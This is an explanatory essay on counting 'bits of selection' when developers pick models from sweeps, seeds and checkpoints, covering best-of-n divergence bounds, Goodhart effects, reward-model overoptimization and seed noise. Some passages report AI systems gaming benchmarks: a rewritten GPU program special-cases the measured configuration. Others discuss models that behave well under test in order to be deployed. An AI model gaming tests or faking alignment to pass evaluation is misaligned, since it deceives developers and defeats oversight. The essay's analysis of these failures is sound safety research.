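# Counting the bits of selection in hyperparameter sweeps, seeds and checkpoint choice

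## What is being selected, and what is a bit of selection?

Selection bits measure how strongly developers shape a machine-learning model by choosing it from among alternatives. Developers train many versions of a model, score them and keep the best. Gradient descent optimizes each version by adjusting its parameters to fit data, and choosing among the versions is a second optimization process on top of that. A simple first estimate of the strength of this selection is the base-2 logarithm of the number of versions compared. Picking one of 8 gives 3 bits, and picking one of 1,000 gives about 10.

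### A training run and the loop around it

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The weights usually start out random. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. This is called gradient descent. A training run is the whole procedure from starting weights to finished model.

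Hyperparameters are settings that gradient descent does not adjust, so someone has to choose them before training starts. They include the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of examples in a batch. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Developing Models* illustrates the difference between hyperparameters and what the algorithm learns with a decision tree, a model that keeps splitting its data in two. The algorithm finds the splits, while the depth of the tree is a hyperparameter. The hyperparameters, data, architecture and training objective together make up the recipe.

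A recipe still leaves some things to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, fixes those. The same recipe with another seed gives a different model, sometimes a noticeably better one. In a blog post, Jones describes a debate over whether the seed is a legitimate hyperparameter or whether results that depend on it deserve suspicion. Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on one image-recognition benchmark in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021).

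A run also yields more than one model, because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints or whole runs requires data that gradient descent has not fitted, so developers hold some back as a validation set. A model's result on this set is its validation score.

Suppose a company wants a model, call it Lark, that summarises doctors' letters. It runs a hyperparameter sweep, training 16 versions that cover every combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes. It scores all 16 on 500 letters from the validation set, then runs the winning recipe under four new seeds and keeps the best run. That run has eight checkpoints, and the company takes the sixth because it scores higher than the last. Two engineers each train that checkpoint further in a different way. The company runs a safety test on both resulting models and releases the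 one that invents fewer diagnoses.

Every weight change in that story happened in the inner loop, gradient descent within one training run. Everything else happened in the outer loop, the developers' cycle of training, scoring, choosing and trying again. A candidate is anything the developers score in the outer loop and could have chosen. The validation score never enters the gradient and affects Lark only through the developers' choice of which candidates to keep. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that using a test to choose between candidates is very different from training against it.

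*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how repeated evaluation and hyperparameter tuning can fit a model to a benchmark that was never in its training data. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the software that surrounds another model. In 115 of 162 runs, the final candidate's score on fresh test data was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Either overfitting through selection or a harder test set could produce this gap, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

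The outer loop can run without people. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits training code, runs short experiments and keeps whatever reduces the validation loss. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog) had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest of those methods also held up on a benchmark that wasn't used in the search.

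### Why anyone counts

The 500 letters stand in for all the letters Lark will ever summarise, and the safety test stands in for something much harder to write down. Both produce proxy scores, which developers can measure and select by in place of the quality they want.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, explains why optimizing hard for a proxy tends to go wrong in a particular direction. Suppose a powerful AI is given the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible, in the hope that this will make people happy. The top-scoring plan fills space with microscopic smileys, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. This is worse than the random sort of smile one would expect if the only problem were that "smile" is ambiguous, because a maximizer sets whatever the score leaves free to whichever value raises the score. Yudkowsky adds that a single stage that ranks options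 and takes the top one can be enough to bring back the extreme solution, however mild the other stages are. He was describing stages in an AI's own reasoning, but a developer who ranks checkpoints and takes the top one adds the same kind of stage outside the model.

Smith found a small case of this with no gradient and no learning from earlier attempts. Smith repeatedly asked a language model, from scratch each time, for a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA, and scored each program on a small synthetic test and on a benchmark of 53 real datasets. Smith then simulated a developer who draws N programs and keeps the one with the best synthetic score. In one pool of 114 programs, the winner's real-data result got worse as N grew, because larger draws were more likely to include the one program that had the top synthetic score but did badly on real data. A second pool, from a different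 prompt, had no such program, and the winner's real-data result improved with N and then levelled off. This is decent evidence that selection alone can cause the problem, though one bad program in 114 is thin evidence about how common it is.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, has more cases and a less clean separation. Three commercial language models rewrote programs for a graphics chip, and a simple loop kept each rewrite only if it beat the incumbent's speed score on a set of measured configurations. Of 53 wins, 16 failed to carry over to a configuration that the loop had never measured. One winner contained a special path for the measured case: about eight times as fast as the original there, and 0.9 times as fast on the unmeasured one. Nobody had asked for gaming. Gallego puts it down to selection pressure alone, which seems too strong, since the models received detailed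 feedback after every round and the notes behind that winner refer to "the benchmark case". (Two of the 16 failures were also innocent, with the hardware already at its limit.)

Evidence on best-of-n, which means drawing n independent candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one, suggests that more selection can help or hurt, so it is useful to measure how much has been done. Most of this evidence concerns answers drawn from a finished language model and scored by a second model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality commonly rises with n and then falls, as large draws turn up atypical answers that the scoring model misjudges. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. When quality rises and then falls, a developer would want to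 know where the peak is and how far along the curve a given amount of selection has gone.

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, points out that companies test a model before deploying it and go back to training if they dislike the results, which adds a selection process on top of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Mallen thinks earlier discussion of what AIs will end up wanting paid too little attention to this process. The tests may reject a model that does harmful things for reward. They may also favour a model that behaves well so that it will be deployed and can pursue its own ends, if the developers cannot tell it from a model without that motive.

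Gradient descent also changes the model, and over a long run it makes an enormous number of small adjustments to an enormous number of weights. Keeping one model out of thirty might be trivial by comparison, but it might not be, because the outer loop selects on different scores from the ones in the gradient. To settle this, we need a unit for measuring selection.

### Counting by halves

One bit of selection is one halving of the possibilities. Choosing one of 2 candidates takes one halving, so it gives 1 bit. With 8 candidates, one halving leaves 4, another leaves 2 and a third leaves the winner, which makes 3 bits. Choosing one of 64 gives 6 bits. In general, choosing one of n gives log2 n bits, so each additional bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

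To produce Lark, the company chose among 16 recipes, then 4 seeds, 8 checkpoints and 2 final versions. That makes 1,024 possible paths, so selecting one of them takes 10 bits. The company needed only about thirty scores because it discarded the losers at each stage before producing the next candidates.

An older definition depends on the result and not on the number of candidates. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* to measure how much optimization an outcome reflects, whatever did the optimizing. The calculation ranks all possible outcomes by preference, divides their total number by the number at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result. In an example from MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has reached the top 2/8, or one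 quarter, which gives log2 4 = 2 bits. The best of the eight would give 3 bits and the worst would give 0.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which trained models are not. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore use a default probability distribution in place of the count. For a choice among models the natural default is the base distribution, meaning the probabilities of the possible results if the company took a candidate without looking at its score. If one candidate in 32 would do as well as Lark, then Lark's result stands at 5 bits. Yudkowsky reads the figure as a degree of surprise: how improbable so good a result would be if nothing had been optimizing for it. (The measure has its critics, mostly over where the default distribution is supposed to come from.)

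A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's post objected that the metric doesn't include the number of trials. Much later, another reader distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which is what the searcher put in to get it. Both are measured in bits, so they are easy to confuse.

### Three quantities that share a name

Three quantities are in use, and a toy case shows how they differ. A recipe produces a good model half the time and a bad one otherwise. The company trains two models, scores them without error and keeps the better one.

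Label length is the number of binary digits needed to identify the winning candidate. Here it is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the company had ignored the scores and tossed a coin, because label length depends only on the number of candidates. Lark's 10 bits also measured label length.

Yudkowsky measures the rarity of the result. If the company ends up with a good model, half of the base distribution is at least that good, so the result has 1 bit. If both models are bad, the company keeps a bad one, and the result has 0 bits because every possible outcome is at least as good. Rarity is a property of one particular outcome, and it includes luck. If a company trains a single model and happens to get a one-in-a-thousand result, that result has about 10 bits of rarity, even though the company chose nothing and its label has length zero.

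The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares whole distributions, before and after choosing. Before, the chances of good and bad were 1/2 and 1/2. After, they are 3/4 and 1/4, since the company is stuck with a bad model only when both are bad. For each result, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the choosing has made it, and average those logarithms using the new chances:

3/4 × log2(3/2) + 1/4 × log2(1/2) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits.

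That is well below 1 bit, because half the time the company would have had a good model anyway, and a quarter of the time no choice could help. If it instead kept training models until a good one appeared, the chances of a good and a bad model would become 1 and 0, and the divergence would be exactly 1 bit, the same as the figure based on the rarity of the result. The two figures match whenever selection keeps everything above some line and nothing below it.

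All three can also appear in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so Lark's 10 bits are about 6.9 nats. A reader who mistakes a divergence in nats for one in bits will understate it by almost a third.

Label length is easy to calculate from the number of candidates. It is also an upper bound on the KL divergence, because choosing among n independent draws can make any given result at most n times as likely as a single draw would. The divergence is usually smaller than this bound. For the best of 8 candidates with no tied scores, it is about 1.7 bits, while the label length is 3 bits. Label length does not limit rarity in this way, as the lucky company with its single model shows.

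## How far can picking the best of n candidates move the result?

Picking the best of n candidates moves the result by somewhat less than log2 n bits. We can work out how much less using only each candidate's percentile, the share of the base distribution that scores below it.

If a recipe's scores never tie, a single run is by definition equally likely to land at any percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n independent runs lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The slope of u^n is n·u^(n−1), so picking the best run multiplies the probability of a result near percentile u by that factor. If a single run's score x has density f(x) and percentile F(x), the best run's score has density n·F(x)^(n−1)·f(x). With 10 candidates, the factor is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median.

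The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, weighted by where the winner lands (integrals run from 0 to 1):

∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The integral on the right equals −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, evaluates the integral for exponentially distributed scores. Any other continuous distribution gives the same answer, because the calculation uses only the scores' percentiles.

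| n | log2 n | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Shortfall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 1.44 |

The shortfall approaches 1.44 bits, or one nat, as n grows. It arises because the factor reaches n only at the very top, and the winner usually lands slightly below that. On average ln u is −1/n, and multiplying by the exponent n−1 gives a shortfall of (n−1)/n nats, which is close to 1 when n is large.

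A developer who keeps drawing until a candidate meets a fixed threshold avoids the shortfall. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analyse this method as rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If the threshold is the top 1%, the search takes 100 draws on average and moves the result by the full 6.64 bits. Best-of-100 also takes 100 draws but moves the result by 5.22 bits, partly because in more than a third of cases none of the 100 candidates is in the top 1%.

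### When scores tie

Papers on language models long treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin, which is equivalent to the recipe that gives a good model half the time. For the better of two draws, the formula gives 0.28 bits, but the true divergence is 0.19 bits. As n grows, the true divergence approaches 1 bit, while the formula's value grows without limit.

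Mroueh's proof shows why the error always goes in this direction. A discrete outcome is a continuous percentile with ranges of values grouped together, and grouping values can't increase the difference between two distributions, though it can reduce it.

The size of the gap depends on how probable individual outcomes are. If no outcome has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by 2n(n−1)δ nats, which is negligible as long as n²δ is far below 1. If the best possible outcome has probability ε and nε is large, the gap grows roughly like ln(nε), because further draws change nothing once the best outcome has turned up. They also tested real prompts on a small language model. For "What is the capital of France?", which allows little variation in the answer, the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 draws.

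The formula can fail for whole models when a coarse test gives many of them the same score, even though two training runs with different seeds almost never end in identical weights. If half of all models pass a pass-or-fail safety test, and the company picks at random among those that pass, the test can move the result by at most 1 bit, whether it tries 2 models or 2,000.

Mroueh extends the argument to other measures of how far a distribution has moved. For best-of-n, total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), which is 0.25 for 2 candidates, 0.70 for 10 and 0.945 for 100. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about n/2. It can therefore grow roughly in proportion to n, while the KL divergence grows only logarithmically. This difference affects how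 misleading a faulty score can be.

### At most n times as likely

Since u is at most 1, the factor n·u^(n−1) is at most n. Best-of-n therefore makes any trait at most n times as likely in the result as in a single candidate, including traits that nobody scored. The same bound can be proved more briefly without densities. The winner can have a trait only if at least one of the n candidates has it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for one candidate.

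Suppose one training run in a million produces a model with some dangerous trait, and a model with the trait always gets the best validation score. If the developer picks the best of 100 candidates, the chance that it has the trait is about 1 in 10,000. The developer would need about 693,000 candidates to raise that chance to one half. Singling out a one-in-a-million model takes about 20 bits of selection, and choosing among 100 candidates supplies at most 6.6.

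This is much less reassuring for a trait that is already fairly common. If one run in 20 has the trait and the score favours it just as strongly, the best of 100 runs has it 99.4% of the time. Picking one run from a hundred can't make a one-in-a-million trait likely, so Mallen's worry about models that behave well in order to get deployed depends heavily on how often training produces such models.

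Selection against a trait has no matching limit, and it can be far stronger than selection for one, provided the score penalises the trait. For example, if every model with the trait scores below the median, the best of 100 candidates has the trait only when all 100 score below the median, and the chance of that is 1 in 2^100.

### From bits to score

A developer cares about points on the score more than about bits. To convert one into the other we need the shape of the score distribution, and the usual assumption is a bell curve. The share of a bell curve lying more than z standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). The best of n should sit about where that share equals 1/n, and solving for z gives √(2 ln n). This is right for enormous n and too generous for the numbers anyone uses:

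| n | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | √(2 ln n) | Mroueh's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.44 |

The last column comes from a more general result. If the scores have standard deviation σ and tails no fatter than a bell curve's, then any procedure that moves the distribution by K nats raises the average score by at most σ√(2K). Substituting the best-of-n divergence gives a bound of σ√(2(ln n − (n−1)/n)), which best-of-n already comes close to. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the general bound, because the bound depends only on the base distribution's tails and K.

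Because of the square root, each doubling of the number of candidates adds less than the one before. Going from 1 candidate to 2 adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 500 to 1,000 takes 500 extra runs and adds about 0.20. For Lark, the best of four seeds should score about one standard deviation above an average seed. If that standard deviation is half a point, picking the best seed adds about half a point.

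Beirami and colleagues give another conversion that doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. Among n+1 independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1), or a bit less if scores can tie. The best of Lark's four seeds would outscore a fifth seed 80% of the time.

### When the score is only a proxy

Those gains are in the score used to pick the candidate. How much the quality the developer wants improves depends on how it is related to that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score is the wanted quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed. The gain in score is then split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

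If score and quality have correlation ρ, a winner m standard deviations above average on the score is, on average, ρ·m standard deviations above average on quality. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 100 candidates gains 2.5 standard deviations on the score and 1.25 on quality. Gaining 2.5 on quality would take about two million candidates. In score points, only a quarter (ρ²) of the apparent gain is real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value the most.

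In this simple case more selection is wasteful but never harmful, since the selected model's average quality keeps rising with n. This depends on the errors having thin tails. Suppose the score matches quality exactly, except that one model in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 standard deviations to its score. The top scorer of 100 still averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The top scorer of 1,000 averages only 1.4, because the candidates now usually include a buggy model, which is selected whatever its quality. The average falls to 0.9 at 3,000 candidates, then rises to 1.5 at 10,000, where about ten models are buggy and the best of those is selected. Smith's one bad program in 114 caused harm in much the same way.

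(A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* would rule out that recovery, since it has true quality changing direction at most once as n grows. The bug is a counterexample, even with the quality scale capped to meet the theorem's conditions. The result does hold if average quality itself turns at most once as the score rises.)

A heavy-tailed error acts like an endless supply of such bugs, each rarer and bigger than the last, so quality never recovers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a developer who accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of the base distribution, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error is independent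 and its tail is thin enough, average quality instead rises without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

How selective one can safely be can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study errors that follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed family, and derive a rough rule for safe selection. They suggest keeping no fewer than the top 49% when score and goal correlate at 0.9, and no fewer than the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Loosely, a score that correlates at 0.9 supports picking the better of two candidates. With bell-shaped errors and the same correlation, picking the best of 100 would gain 2.3 standard deviations of real quality.

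A developer can learn little about the best-scoring candidates from a single correlation measured over ordinary ones. The developer would also need to know the size of the rare errors, which are hard to sample.

### What happened with reward models

Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment that most later work builds on. A reward model is a model trained to score answers the way a human judge would. They let one with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human, and called its scores gold. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these proxies to choose the best of n answers from a language model. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

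gold gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that d, which means four times the divergence. They settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so could take more selection before quality fell.

Independent bell-shaped noise can't produce this fall, but heavy-tailed noise could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but the results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They concluded that the errors are probably thin-tailed and that the fall more likely happens because the errors depend on the kind of answer and are large for particular kinds of bad answers.

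Thin tails give no protection in that case. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates and noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scorers will then be mediocre candidates with lucky errors, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a harsher example, in which large errors occur with low quality and optimizing the score drives quality down to zero, faster when the errors have thinner tails. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation that a proxy extrapolates badly far from the answers it was trained on. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length long after length has stopped helping.

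Their experiment left open how much selection a given amount of human judgement can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a bound. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the divergence in nats, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

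Selection beyond about ln(pM) nats therefore brings no further gain and may do harm. Doubling the largest attainable gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew very slowly with M, as predicted, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. The exact shape is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0%, too close to favor either. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the predicted form did significantly better. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to pick the largest of many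 draws from a bell curve. That makes the bell-curve table above a better guide than its crude assumptions suggest.

The chi-squared divergence matters when a developer knows the typical size of the score's errors but not where they fall. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a bound in which the error after selection is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the typical error before it. With Mroueh's figure for best-of-n, that multiplier is n/√(2n−1), which is about 7 for 100 candidates and 22 for 1,000. Over the same range the expected best score rises only from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, so the worst-case error grows faster than the gain. Hsu and colleagues propose estimating how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt and favouring top scorers less when it is heavy. By a heavy tail they mean many answers crowded near the maximum of a bounded scale, unlike Kwa and colleagues'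 rare huge errors.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold. They also observed this on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's scores stayed high. They conclude that best-of-n is not optimal in general and propose a method that discounts unlikely answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly reverse this conclusion. They find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method if the aim is to win head-to-head comparisons and the reward model is mostly right about which of two answers is better. The two papers differ on what to measure, but in both analyses too large an n makes the result worse.

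Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two different methods have optimized, and this applies to any comparison between selection and training. When they optimized the same proxies with both methods, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A model can change in many ways that don't affect its score, and all of them add to the divergence.

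### From answers to training runs

These experiments all sampled answers from a finished language model, where each extra candidate takes little compute. Picard tested 10,000 seeds on a small image benchmark, but a developer of large models can't train thousands of them to release one. Selection among whole runs will therefore mostly stay in the upper rows of the tables, where n is small.

The formula assumes independent draws, one fixed base distribution and a single pick at the end. Several seeds of one recipe fit these assumptions well. Picking the best of Lark's four seeds moves the result by 0.92 bits, compared with the 2 bits needed to label the chosen seed.

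Lark's sweep fits less well because the engineers chose its 16 combinations of settings, and each has its own distribution of results. The n-fold limit still holds, because the chance that the winner has a trait is at most the sum of the candidates' chances, which is 16 times the chance for a candidate picked at random from the sweep. This is true even if the candidates aren't independent, so log2 n is still an upper limit on the divergence.

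The smaller figure, which subtracts 1.44 bits, holds only if the candidates are independent. If a developer could arrange for ten candidates to come one from each tenth of the distribution, the best would always be in the top tenth, and the divergence would be the full 3.3 bits instead of 2.0. Ten near-copies of one model would give almost no divergence, which is a problem when counting checkpoints from the same run.

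Ordinary development breaks the assumption of a single pick more often than any other. The company chose Lark's recipe first, then drew the four seeds from a distribution which that choice had shifted. A program like autoresearch makes a new pick after every experiment. The n-fold limit still holds for each round relative to that round's base distribution, but a trait that was one in a million at the start may be much more common by the tenth round.

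Converting bits into points also requires σ, the spread of scores between runs, and a score that stays the same when the same model is measured again. It is easy to sample a few thousand answers from a language model and measure the spread of their scores, but measuring the spread between training runs requires training the same recipe many times.

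## How much do runs differ, and how much of that is noise?

Selection matters only when candidates differ. If a thousand runs of a recipe all produced the same model, it would still take 10 bits to specify which one was chosen, but the choice would have no effect. Picking the best of ten runs gains about 1.54 standard deviations of the score, so the benefit depends on how large the standard deviation is and how much of it reflects real differences in quality.

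Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting a yes or a no, gives the same result whatever the seed, because its loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried up to 100 seeds on each of 1,965 datasets, and keeping the best seed gained 0.000 on average. Those datasets come from the paper's full set of 2,047, most of which are small tables.

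### Spread between seeds

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown with some randomness, so its seed matters. Roth measured how much higher the AUC was for the best of K seeds than for the average seed. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Seeds tried (K) | Measured gain in AUC | Bell curve with standard deviation 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|
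| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Roth fits these gains with 0.00455·ln K + 0.00552, which is accurate over this range but gives a gain of 0.0055 for a single seed, where the gain must be zero. The last column multiplies the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution by 0.0105, and it matches every measured figure. Random variation between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 AUC, is therefore enough to explain the gains.

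Roth's paper also gives a much larger figure for ten seeds, +0.045, with a gain on 92% of datasets. This comes from a separate experiment that tried only ten seeds, while the +0.016 comes from the experiment that varied K, the only one the formula describes. Roth doesn't explain the gap. An offset between the two procedures that each experiment compares may explain it. When Roth tested picking the best of k different configurations, the "gain" was −0.021 even at k = 1, where there was nothing to pick from. The experiment that varied K gives exactly zero for logistic regression, as it should, so its figures look more reliable.

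A neural network's accuracy also varies with the seed. In 2021 Picard trained a small image classifier from 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each run taking 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard called the extreme seeds black swans, which seems too strong. The best seed was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve would typically be about 3.9 above. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points and a range of about half a point. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably understate the variation.

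Few people have repeated this with large language models, because each run costs so much. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small ones, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, except in two of the largest runs, where the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. Selection clearly helps there, since a developer can throw away a failed run, but it may not save much compute. Statistics of the weights separated the failed runs from the others, but their predictions were reliable only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

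### Lucky seeds on a second test

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stayed constant after training had converged. But every run was tested on the same images, so the better seeds may only have suited those images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths, split the CIFAR-10 test set in two, and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 4 epochs (passes through the training data), they did. After 64 epochs, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs led by only 0.02 points.

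Two equally good models can easily get different scores. Suppose 20 of Lark's 500 validation letters are borderline, so each run has a 50% chance of summarizing each one correctly, and every run handles the other 480 the same way. The number of correct summaries then has a standard deviation of √(20 × ¼) ≈ 2.2 letters, or 0.45 points. On a fresh set of letters, different ones would be borderline, and the run that got lucky on the first set would have no advantage.

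Jordan found that errors in fully trained networks behave almost exactly like this. Treating every image as an independent coin flip, with its own bias, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much real quality varies:

real variance ≈ variance of test scores − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here n is the number of test examples and pᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The exact version multiplies the result by n/(n−1). For the 64-epoch runs, the standard deviation of real quality comes out at 0.033 points.

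Let r be the share of the variance in scores that is real, which is the ρ² of the earlier calculation for proxy scores. In this case it is 0.033²/0.149², or about 0.05. As in that calculation, only a share r of the apparent gain is real on average, and the rest disappears when someone tests the run on new data. Jordan's measurements give the following for the best of ten seeds, in percentage points:

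| Training | Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of real quality | r | Apparent gain | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 | 3.45 | 2.97 |

In the second row, the winner appears to classify 23 more images correctly out of 10,000 than an average run, but on 10,000 new images the difference would be about one image.

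BERT is a language model from 2018 that comes in two sizes, and Jordan fine-tuned each 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller one, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so the low r seems right. Training the larger one is unstable, and its seeds produce real differences in quality. The estimated real gain of 2.97 points is probably still too high, because it assumes a symmetric bell curve. If most of the spread comes from failed runs, the best runs are closer to the average than the worst runs are.

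Noise also reduces the selection bits. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent, noiselessly scored candidates that would give the same gain as the real ones. The ten fully trained CIFAR-10 seeds have an effective number of less than two. Picking the best-scoring seed moves the distribution of scores by 2.0 bits but the distribution of real quality by only about 0.08 bits.

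A larger test set would help little, because the seeds barely differ in quality. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.5 would take nearly 200,000 test images, and even then picking the best of ten seeds would gain only about 0.04 points.

Picard's networks were less accurate than Jordan's, so Jordan's figures don't carry over directly. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the error rate, as it does in a formula Jordan derives for two-class problems, noise alone would give Picard's networks a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. Picard observed 0.23 in the short runs and 0.20 in the longer ones, so intrinsically good seeds would explain little of the variation. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports 10,000 runs at each of several settings of a much faster recipe. In every case, the real variance was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores.

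Roth also regards gains from choosing seeds as pure noise, because they almost vanish on large datasets. The evidence for this is weaker than Jordan's. Sampling noise should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, or by a factor of 6.3 between 50 and 2,000 rows and 1.6 between 2,000 and 5,000. Roth's average gains shrank by factors of 2.3 and 8 over the same ranges. The eightfold drop comes where the experiment switches from one group of 239 datasets to another of 152, so the change of datasets may explain some of it. Roth assumes that all seeds have the same true quality and acknowledges not having measured this.

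### Settings and checkpoints

Differences between settings are more likely to be real than differences between seeds. Roth found that on datasets cut to 100,000 rows, the gain from picking the best seed had fallen to 0.003 AUC, but picking the best of several configurations, drawn from three kinds of algorithm, still gave an apparent gain of 0.035. Roth attributes this remaining gain to some algorithms being better for the data.

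Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, looked at what happens as settings get close to the best ones. They trained a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, each with 1,024 random combinations of settings. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings, they took eight of the image classifier's combinations, ranging from good to bad, and retrained each one 128 times. Bad combinations gave erratic results, but for each of the better ones, the scores under different seeds formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points.

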